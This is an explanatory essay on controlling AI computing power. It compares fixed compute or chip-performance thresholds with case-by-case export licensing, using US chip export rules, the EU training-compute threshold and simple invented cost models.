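# Case-by-case licensing and fixed thresholds as ways to control dangerous computing power

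## What is controlled, and the two ways of controlling it

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do large amounts of arithmetic, and the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models need vast quantities of it. Several governments now restrict who may have it or what people may do with it. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union attaches legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of arithmetic. A government can set such limits by fixing a number in advance and applying it to everyone, or by having officials judge each request. Most real systems do some of both, so it is useful to ask which parts of a system are fixed and which parts officials decide.

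Two dangers motivate these limits. A rival state may use the compute for military purposes, which is a large part of why the US has controls on China. A developer anywhere may also build an AI system that could cause severe harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives automated hacking as an example of a worrying ability. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

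### Why compute is a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns from the data) and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Data and algorithms are information, which can be copied at almost no cost once published. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging it, and capacity that one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. Officials can also count chips and look up their rated speed.

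Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a cluster of 100,000 needs around 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are being used for.

The supply chain for AI chips is also very narrow. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, the five biggest designers of AI chips had shipped some 20 million by late 2025. Around half came from Nvidia, whose chips made up more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch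 firm, makes, and on fast memory that comes mostly from three suppliers. A government that can influence these few firms can influence most of the world's supply. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

Control over hardware also works much better before a model exists than after. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models (the learned numbers that make up the model) come to about one terabyte, and anyone who has them can copy them.

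Still, compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Small specialized models can be harmful too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists ways to make a model more capable with the same training compute, such as letting it compute for longer when it answers or training it on a stronger model's outputs.

### Sale, rental and the training run

Anyone who wants to use AI chips has to own them or rent time on them, usually from a cloud provider. A government can regulate owning chips, renting time on them, or training models.

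Governments control chip sales mainly through export law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS requires a license to ship chips above a certain speed to certain destinations, and it measures speed by total processing performance (TPP).

Renting needs separate treatment because much of the industry rents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. It also estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5% of global compute, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

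BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing fell outside the US export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent time on the same chip in a third country. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Reaching that figure takes more than 570 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

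A control on the training run applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week (604,800 seconds) at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The European Union's threshold is 10^25. To reach it in ten weeks, a developer would need about 5,300 of those chips running at peak speed, and more in practice because real training runs are slower.

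A developer can estimate this total before it starts, so the law can require it to report, get permission or stop before the model exists. Such a requirement is a training-run gate. It applies to a country's own developers, whereas export controls are about who else gets the hardware. The gate is therefore better suited to preventing severely harmful AI systems, and controls on sale and rental to preventing military use by a rival. This division is not strict, since Barnett's proposal to stop dangerous training everywhere depends on tracking chips from the factory onward.

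### Bright-line rules and discretionary licensing

A bright-line rule is one whose result follows from a fact that can be measured in advance, such as a number of operations. The threshold is the number at which a duty begins or the law bars an activity. Under the EU rule, for example, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. The Commission does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous before the duty applies.

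Under discretionary licensing, officials weigh each request and may approve it, deny it or attach conditions. For example, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell H200 chips to a buyer in China files an application, and the bureau and other agencies decide. Two sellers of the same chip can get different answers because their customers differ.

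A fixed threshold considers only one number, which is both its appeal and its weakness. Heim and Koessler concede that some models above a compute threshold will pose little concern (over-inclusion) and that some below it could pose serious risks (under-inclusion). Officials who decide case by case can consider other factors, but they need time and expertise to do so, and every applicant has a reason to try to persuade them.

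### The four parts of a control system

Any system of control has to settle four separate matters, and its designers can set a fixed rule for each or leave it to judgment. Calling the whole system "rule-based" or "discretionary" tends to hide these separate choices.

| Part | What it settles | If fixed | If left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who must ask | Anyone above a stated number of TPP or FLOP | Anyone whose plans look risky to officials |
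| Review policy | How officials judge a request | Refuse every request, or grant every one that meets listed criteria | Weigh the buyer, the use and the likely effects |
| Conditions | What the permit holder must do | Ship no more than a stated quantity | Take "adequate" security measures |
| Checks afterwards | How the government learns whether the holder complied | A report or an inspection on set dates | Inspection when and how officials see fit |

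A single rule can combine a fixed threshold with terms that require judgment. The November 2026 rental rule sets a precise threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but the duty arises only where the supplier has "knowledge" of how its customer will use the chips. The total also covers all "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and operate as a unified whole, so an operator can know the threshold and still be unsure whether it exceeds it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises operators with several sites to work out whether those sites count as one.

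Researchers disagree about when regulators should use judgment. Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses, so they would use a fixed compute threshold as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and say governments should be ready to change the metric as well as the threshold's value.

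Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would settle much more by fixed rules. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, one state can hardly prove to another that it has deleted every copy, so a single wrong approval might be impossible to undo. That premise leaves little room for weighing cases, and most of the disagreement is over whether to accept it. If mistakes are recoverable, a filter followed by case-by-case judgment looks sensible, and a prohibition seems to stop too much harmless work. Even Barnett's regime requires some judgment, since it would let some narrow and safe training runs proceed, and somebody has to decide which ones.

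### The range from a ban to no control

The labels that governments use for review policies are easy to misread. From strictest to loosest, the options are roughly as follows.

1. Flat ban. There is nothing to apply for. Barnett's proposal belongs here: states would prohibit all training above a compute threshold and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers.
2. Presumption of denial. A company may apply, but officials start from "no" and the applicant has to move them.
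3. Case-by-case review. Officials start without a declared leaning. (Some rules go a step further, to a presumption of approval, where officials need a reason to refuse.)
4. Notify-and-wait. The company tells the government what it plans, waits a set number of days and goes ahead unless officials object.
5. License exception. This is a standing permission to export without applying, if the exporter meets stated conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, contained one for small quantities. As the law firm Faegre Drinker summarized it, exporters could send any one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.
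6. No control, which was the position of cloud rental under US export law until November 2026.

A duty only to report is the weakest form of control. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, was mostly of this type. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but they did not have to wait for an answer.

The controls on this list run from strictest to least strict, but discretion is greatest in the middle. A flat ban and a license exception are both bright-line rules, so a preference for fixed thresholds doesn't show whether someone wants tight or loose control.

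The labels in the middle describe where officials start, and their decisions can differ from that starting point. If officials refuse every application under "case-by-case review", the effect is a ban. The starting point still affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is no longer the default.

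### Four tests

Four tests help in comparing the two instruments, but they can conflict. For example, a precise threshold makes planning easy for honest exporters, but equally easy for evaders.

An instrument is predictable if a company can tell, before it commits money, whether it may go ahead and on what terms, and if that answer holds long enough to be useful. It withstands lobbying pressure if a company with no access to ministers, legislators or licensing officials would get the same outcome. Leakage is controlled computing power reaching people the control is meant to exclude, and a good instrument keeps the total small. Leakage includes lawful routes, such as renting a chip that one may not buy, and unlawful diversion, in which goods go to a user or a use that nobody authorized. The test of administrative capacity is whether an agency can run the system properly with the staff, technical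 skill and information that it has or could realistically obtain.

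## When a fixed rule should do better than case-by-case judgment

Lawyers and economists were debating this choice, which they call "rules versus standards", long before anyone regulated compute. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which somebody has to interpret later. A fixed compute threshold is likewise a rule, and case-by-case licensing applies a standard.

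### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, illustrates the choice with airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once their likely accidents would cost more than training a replacement. It could bar all pilots from flying once they turn sixty, or bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". It could also publish tables of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, and disqualify pilots with particular combinations.

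Diver judges these versions by three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone takes its words to mean the same thing, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots (over-inclusion) and may let unfit younger ones fly (under-inclusion). The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use. Officials will interpret "unreasonable risk" differently, so it produces errors too, even though it appears to match the regulator's aim exactly. People can easily overlook those errors and compare a rule's visible mistakes with a standard that somebody applies perfectly.

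In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration set 60 as the mandatory retirement age for airline pilots, while conceding that the medical data did not point to any particular age. About twenty years later, Congress ordered a study of the rule. The study panel examined many medical and simulator tests and found none that predicted loss of function well enough to replace the age limit. Diver concludes that there is little use in complaining about a crude proxy until someone has a better one.

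Before a training run, there is no finished model to test, so compute may be the best available basis for a rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things a regulator could set a limit on. Training compute is convenient but crude, a model's capabilities are a better proxy for risk, and an estimate of the risk itself would be ideal in theory but is still highly unreliable. Once the model has been trained, there is better evidence, and relying on compute alone is much harder to defend.

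A fixed rule can also directly limit the danger a regulator cares about. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to rely heavily on such a limit.

### Paying before or paying after

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ largely in when the government works out what the law requires. It does this before people act if it writes a rule, but as cases come up if it uses a standard, and then it has to repeat some of the work for each case. A rule therefore becomes more attractive as the number of cases grows.

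Diver sorts the costs into four categories, adapted loosely from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974): the rate at which people comply, the errors of over- and under-inclusion, the cost of writing the rule and the cost of applying it. The cost of writing a rule includes both research and reaching agreement among the people with a say in it, which gets harder when the text makes a definite choice between their values.

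Two American agencies illustrate how the number of cases affects the choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, received about 120 applications a year in the 1970s. The office decided them centrally, using broad factors such as the "convenience and needs" of the community. The Social Security Administration received more than a million disability claims a year. Fifty state agencies made the first decisions, and about 700 judges heard appeals. In 1978 the Administration adopted a grid in which a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity determine the result in a large share of cases. Diver defends both systems as sensible for their circumstances.

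The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, favored precise rules more generally and recommended them to the banking agencies too. The Comptroller's record gives that view some support. The approval rate was 18% in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on the year. Senate investigators also found that the office's reviewers often disagreed with one another. Diver criticizes the immigration service more harshly. It had about 90,000 applications for permanent residence in 1977 and decided them partly by undefined "discretion". When applicants appealed a refusal, the service eventually reversed itself more than 90% of the time.

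His other examples give a fair idea of which features push in which direction.

| Feature | Favors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases, each of small importance | Fixed rule | Drivers' licenses |
| Many scattered officials who are hard to supervise | Fixed rule | Workplace safety inspection |
| Violations that are easy to hide | Fixed rule | Unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals |
| Harm that varies widely between similar-looking cases | Judgment | The same pollutant in different streams |
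| A few large decisions about complicated situations | Judgment | Letting a new bank into a local market |

These features also help explain why licensing standards tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. Officials use a licensing standard mostly to predict how an applicant will behave, which is harder to reduce to a number than a rule about how people must behave. By this reasoning, an application to sell thousands of AI chips to a named buyer resembles an application for a bank charter, and an application for a small routine shipment is closer to one for a driver's license.

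### A simple cost model

A simple model puts most of this into two lines:

Cost of a fixed rule = R + n × e_r × L

Cost of judging each case = n × (c + e_s × L)

R is the one-time cost of writing the rule, n is the number of cases that come up while it is in force, and c is the cost of reviewing one case. The rule gets a share e_r of cases wrong, and officials get a share e_s wrong (the "s" stands for "standard"). L is the average loss from one error. The model leaves out the cost of applying the rule, which is close to zero when applying it means looking up a chip's rated speed.

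The rule is cheaper when

n × [c − (e_r − e_s) × L] > R

The part in square brackets is what the rule saves on each case, which is the cost of a review minus the loss from any extra errors. Over enough cases, these savings will cover the cost of writing the rule, but only if the saving per case is positive.

The figures below are invented. In every row, writing the rule costs $2 million, a review costs $5,000 and the rule is wrong in 8% of cases.

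| Loss per error (L) | Officials' error rate (e_s) | Rule's saving per case | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | $2,000 | 1,000 cases |
| $200,000 | 5% | −$1,000 | Never |
| $200,000 | 9% | $7,000 | About 286 cases |

At 1,000 cases in the top row, licensing and the fixed rule each cost $10 million. Doubling the loss per error removes the rule's advantage altogether, because its extra mistakes then cost more than the reviews it avoids. This happens once the loss exceeds about $167,000 per error.

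The bottom row shows what happens if pressure on officials makes them err more often. A small increase is enough to favor the rule. With a loss of $200,000, once the officials' error rate passes 5.5%, the rule is cheaper if there are enough cases. At 6%, it is cheaper above 2,000 cases. A government that has only a rough idea of its officials' error rate can't tell which of these situations it is in.

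### Pressure on officials

Lobbying is one reason officials err more often. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, describes two main explanations of why governments regulate. The "public interest" theory is that regulation meets a public demand to correct inefficient or unfair market practices. He finds this theory deficient in several ways. The other explanation is capture theory, in which regulation tends to serve organized groups, often the industry it is supposed to restrain.

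The mechanism works even when officials are honest. Pilots are few and unionized, and each has a lot to lose from early retirement, while passengers are numerous and scattered, and each gains a little safety. As Diver points out, the loudest lobby may simply be the one that is easiest to organize. Regulators then hear far more about one kind of error than the other.

Discretionary licensing lets an applicant argue its case every time it applies. Vague criteria can also benefit established companies. Diver gives the example of television licensing, where preparing an application for a major market cost about $250,000 in 1969, and there were only 17 contested hearings between rival applicants from 1961 to 1978. The big networks opposed clearer criteria. A chip company with a large legal department might similarly benefit from vague criteria if its smaller rivals can't afford the legal work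 needed to apply.

Lobbyists can influence rules too, and a rule they have shaped is wrong in every case it covers until somebody changes it. But a rule gives them fewer occasions to apply pressure, and a request to change it is made in public and affects a whole class of people. The pilots' union spent about two decades fighting the age limit in the courts, at the agency and in Congress. Individual pilots petitioned for exemptions, and the agency refused them all without a hearing. The union finally obtained the medical study, which recommended keeping the rule. This is only one case, and the agency was unusually stubborn. Still, lobbying seems on balance a reason to prefer rules, provided that they are written in public and exceptions are rare, since an agency that grants waivers freely is back to judging case by case.

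### Being believed

Rules can also help by changing what people expect the government to do, an advantage the model leaves out. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government free to do what seems best at each moment can end up worse off than one that has committed to a rule, because people anticipate what it will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It announces that it will not pay for flood defenses, but people build anyway because they correctly expect that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible choice.

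The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose officials announce that they will refuse licenses for a certain product. A company develops it anyway and builds up stock, expecting that officials will be reluctant to make it write off the investment. By the time the company applies, approval may be the better option, considered on its own. The announced policy can therefore fail even if every official acts in good faith. A company may also be unwilling to invest on a promise of approval if officials can change their minds after the money is spent.

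A published threshold helps only if it is hard to change. The AI Diffusion Rule contained exact numbers, but BIS abandoned it within months, so those numbers would not have helped an exporter who had planned around them. If an agency can rewrite its threshold whenever the current one becomes inconvenient, companies have little reason to expect it to last, just as people have little reason to believe a government that says it won't protect houses built on a flood plain.

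So the difficulty of revising a rule, which is a disadvantage in the model, also makes the rule credible. This is a problem for compute, because the technology changes quickly and a government needs to revise its numbers. A formula that moved the threshold automatically might be credible and still keep up with the technology, but whoever wrote it would have to know in advance how danger will change with compute.

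### Putting compute into the model

Chip licensing, like bank chartering, involves few cases, but the stakes are much larger. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year for the H200 and similar chips. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that much of the risk from frontier AI could come from a small number of decisions by developers, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

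With 100 cases, an invented loss of $50 million per error, and the other figures from the top row of the table, the rule costs $402 million and case-by-case judgment about $250 million, almost all of it from errors. Judgment would still be cheaper if the government spent $500,000 on each review, a hundred times the figure in the table. But if the officials' error rate rises to 9%, the rule is cheaper from the fourth case onward. When stakes are high, the method with the lower error rate is cheaper, and the costs of writing the rule and reviewing cases hardly matter. Careful review is plausibly more accurate when officials have the time and expertise, but high stakes also give applicants the most reason to lobby.

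The number of cases also depends on the part of the system. Officials may judge only a few hundred applications, but the trigger, which determines who has to apply, must sort every shipment of computing hardware. Reviewing 100,000 shipments at $5,000 each would cost $500 million, not including the cost of errors. This is a good argument for a fixed trigger followed by judgment. A compute threshold used as an initial filter follows much the same logic as the disability system, which uses simple tests to settle the clear cases at both extremes and finer criteria for the rest.

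Rapid technical change weakens the case for a rule. With the figures from the top row and 200 cases a year, a rule has to last more than five years to repay the cost of writing it. If it has to be replaced every two years, the government spends another $2 million for every 400 cases, and judging them individually would be cheaper. The rule's error rate probably also rises as it ages. Officials who judge individual cases have to keep up with the technology too, but they can apply what they learn to the next application without amending a rule. R may also understate the cost of a badly chosen first rule because, as Bommasani and colleagues argue, early policy choices can constrain later ones for a long time.

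One response is to start with judgment and write the rule later. US disability law roughly followed this order. Congress defined disability in one broad sentence in 1956, the agency added detailed medical guidelines, and the grid came in 1978, when officials had two decades of claims to draw on. New agencies are often tempted to do the reverse. Soon after its creation, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration turned thousands of voluntary industry guidelines into binding standards, and only much later began to deal with the ones that made little sense. Starting with judgment also depends on early mistakes being tolerable, and people disagree about whether they would be with advanced AI.

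Adversaries create a different difficulty because they can change the rule's error rate, which the model holds constant, as though cases arrived at random. Chip designers can see from a published threshold how fast a chip may be, and developers can see when to stop counting on going unnoticed, so products and training runs will tend to collect just below the line. How much this matters depends on how well the measure tracks what the government is worried about. Diver observes that mistakes about borderline cases do less harm than mistakes about extreme ones, since a borderline disability claimant may have some means of support either way. Similarly, if TPP tracks military usefulness closely, a chip just under the threshold is only slightly less useful than one just over it, and the error is small. But if TPP tracks usefulness poorly, the chip under the line may be just as useful for the purpose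 that worries the government, and officials who can consider the purpose of a sale have an advantage.

Case-by-case reviewers have less of an advantage over a fixed rule when applicants lie. An applicant can invent a harmless customer, and a reviewer who relies on the customer's identity then does worse than a rule that ignores it. Diver expects precise rules to work better against violations that are easy to conceal, because such rules are cheaper to enforce. The risk of evasion is therefore a reason for judgment when people design around the threshold, but a reason for a clear rule when they conceal what they are doing.

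Finally, the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Blocking a harmless sale costs a company some revenue, while approving a harmful one could help an adversary for years. The comparison can account for this by using a separate loss for each error instead of the single loss L. In another invented example, wrongly blocking a case costs $50,000 and wrongly permitting one costs $1 million. A strict threshold wrongly blocks 7% of cases and wrongly permits 1%, while officials wrongly block 1% and wrongly permit 4%.

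The officials make mistakes in 5% of cases and the threshold in 8%. But the threshold's errors cost an average of $13,500 per case, while the officials' errors cost $40,500, plus $5,000 for the review. The rule is therefore cheaper from the 63rd case. If the government loosens the threshold so that it wrongly blocks 1% of cases and wrongly permits 7%, the average cost of its errors rises to $70,500 and the rule is never cheaper. The level of the threshold can therefore matter more than the choice between a threshold and case-by-case review.

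Multiplying probabilities by losses is also a doubtful guide when one of the losses is irreversible, as Barnett fears a wrong approval could be.

### Where the theory gives no answer

Most of these comparisons depend on the error rates, which are almost impossible to know for compute controls. Officials never find out what a refused buyer would have done with the chips, and they may not find out what an approved buyer did. The immigration service's reversals are a rare case with figures, but even these show only that the service disagreed with its earlier decisions.

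The model also adds up cases as if they were independent. But chips accumulate, so a series of shipments to one country can each look reasonable and still add up to a cluster that officials would have refused as a single request. A fixed cap on the total would catch this, and so would a licensing office that keeps good running totals, but the theory can't be used to predict whether a particular office will keep them.

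People also disagree about what counts as an error. A government may want to slow a rival's military and also keep its own chipmakers profitable, so the same sale can fail one aim and serve the other. Koessler and colleagues say that setting an acceptable level of risk involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices, but regulators may prefer to avoid them. Diver expects agencies under intense political conflict to choose vague wording, because a clear rule exposes the choice of values behind it and gives opponents something definite to attack.

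## How a compute threshold is measured, and how it ages

A chip's speed and a training run's total arithmetic are proxies for what people can do with the chip or the model, which is harder to observe. These proxies become less reliable as engineers learn to do more with the same amount of arithmetic.

### Scoring a chip

Current US export rules score chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

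Most AI computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these combined steps a chip can do per second. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. On 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations, it performs about 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288. An exporter has to use the highest of these scores. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP is based on the ordinary "dense"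 speed.

This formula is the second attempt by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) multiplied speed by bit length without defining an "operation". Companies complained that the word had no consistent meaning in the industry, and BIS agreed. The 2022 rule also based bit length on the largest number going into or coming out of an operation. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reader could have scored some chips four times too high. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced TPP, uses only the bit length of the numbers going into the multiplication.

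### Chips built to fit under the line

From October 2022, exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition matters for large clusters because developers split a training run among thousands of chips that continually swap results, and chips with slow links spend more of their time idle.

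Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, Nvidia cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second and left the other main specifications virtually unchanged. Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* lists the same 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The A800 was therefore still over the speed threshold, but it needed no license under this rule because its link was too slow to meet the second condition.

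Nvidia made the H800 by reducing the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, while keeping a score more than three times the threshold. It also removed nearly all of the chip's 64-bit arithmetic capacity, which is a serious loss for scientific simulation but hardly matters for AI. The slower link made large training runs harder, though good engineers could recover much of the lost performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, partly by arranging the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

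By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the link condition, as the National Law Review noted, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the operative text doesn't contain it.) The change ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

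BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Only circuits made with newer, non-planar transistors count toward the area. Without this measure, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its performance density would still be about 6.0.

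The 2023 rule has an upper and a lower tier:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The half-size A100 would fall here.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sellers could ship lower-tier chips to China under a 25-day notify-and-wait procedure. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

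Nvidia responded with three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The L20 scores 1,912 with a density of about 3.14. The L2 is much denser but scores only 1,544, just under the 1,600 at which the density limits start to apply.

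| Chip | TPP | Link (GB per second) | Density | Over the 2022 line? | Over the 2023 lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 had 85% less arithmetic capacity than the H100, a far bigger loss than a slower link. But it kept the fast link and had more memory, which it could read about 19% faster. This made it weak for training but quite good for running a finished model, because generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and the speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. TPP doesn't measure memory. In January 2026, after several reversals over the H20, BIS eased its review policy for the H200 and similar chips and set a limit on memory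 bandwidth alongside TPP.

Designing a chip to stay under the threshold doesn't always work. AMD prepared a chip called the MI309 for China, but it was still too fast to get a US export license, according to TechPowerUp's *Chinese Research Institute Utilizing "Banned" NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. The 4,800 threshold also covered products that BIS was less worried about. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, scores about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China to get below the threshold.

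How well a chip threshold works therefore depends on what it forces the designer to give up. Nvidia could comply with the 2022 rule by making a cut that its customers could partly work around. To comply with the 2023 rule, it had to give up most of what they wanted for training, but little of what they wanted for running models.

### Estimating a training run

For training compute, the usual estimate is

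Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. Processing each token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes

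6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but 4% below the 10^26 line that the revoked US executive order used.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 and put the model well above the threshold.

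A second method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier A100 example, and adjusts for the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, training the 400-billion-parameter model would occupy about 31,000 H100s for 90 days. Heim and Koessler consider this kind of outside check a major advantage of compute, since a cloud provider can verify how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

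There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler don't think the details matter very much, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two equals only about six months of growth. That reasoning is adequate for a regulator that wants to find the biggest models, but less so for a developer whose run is measured at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, because a 5% difference in the count determines whether it has a legal duty.

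Unlike TPP, a count of operations gives no extra weight to numbers with more bits. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can finish its run in about half the time, but the operation count stays the same. Anyone who knows the bit length can still convert one measure into the other. The November 2026 threshold for rented chips, 12,000,000 TPP, equals about 758 H100s. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations.

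According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rental rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using enough computing power to train or run advanced models. A site just under the threshold would be very slow for the largest training runs, but could still run finished models for many users. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it considers them less of a threat, but a TPP figure could not be used to make that distinction.

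### What else belongs in the total

The formula covers pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring system rewards good attempts. They may also use synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

Lawmakers have to decide which activities count toward a compute threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act favors counting any activity meant to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The US executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

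What counts toward the total can decide a close case. If fine-tuning adds 5% to the training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26 operations and crosses the higher threshold. Generating synthetic data could have the same effect. Writing text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of the same size that writes six trillion tokens performs 4.8 × 10^24 operations, also 5% of the original total. For reinforcement learning, a full count would include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

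Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute. They also point out that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

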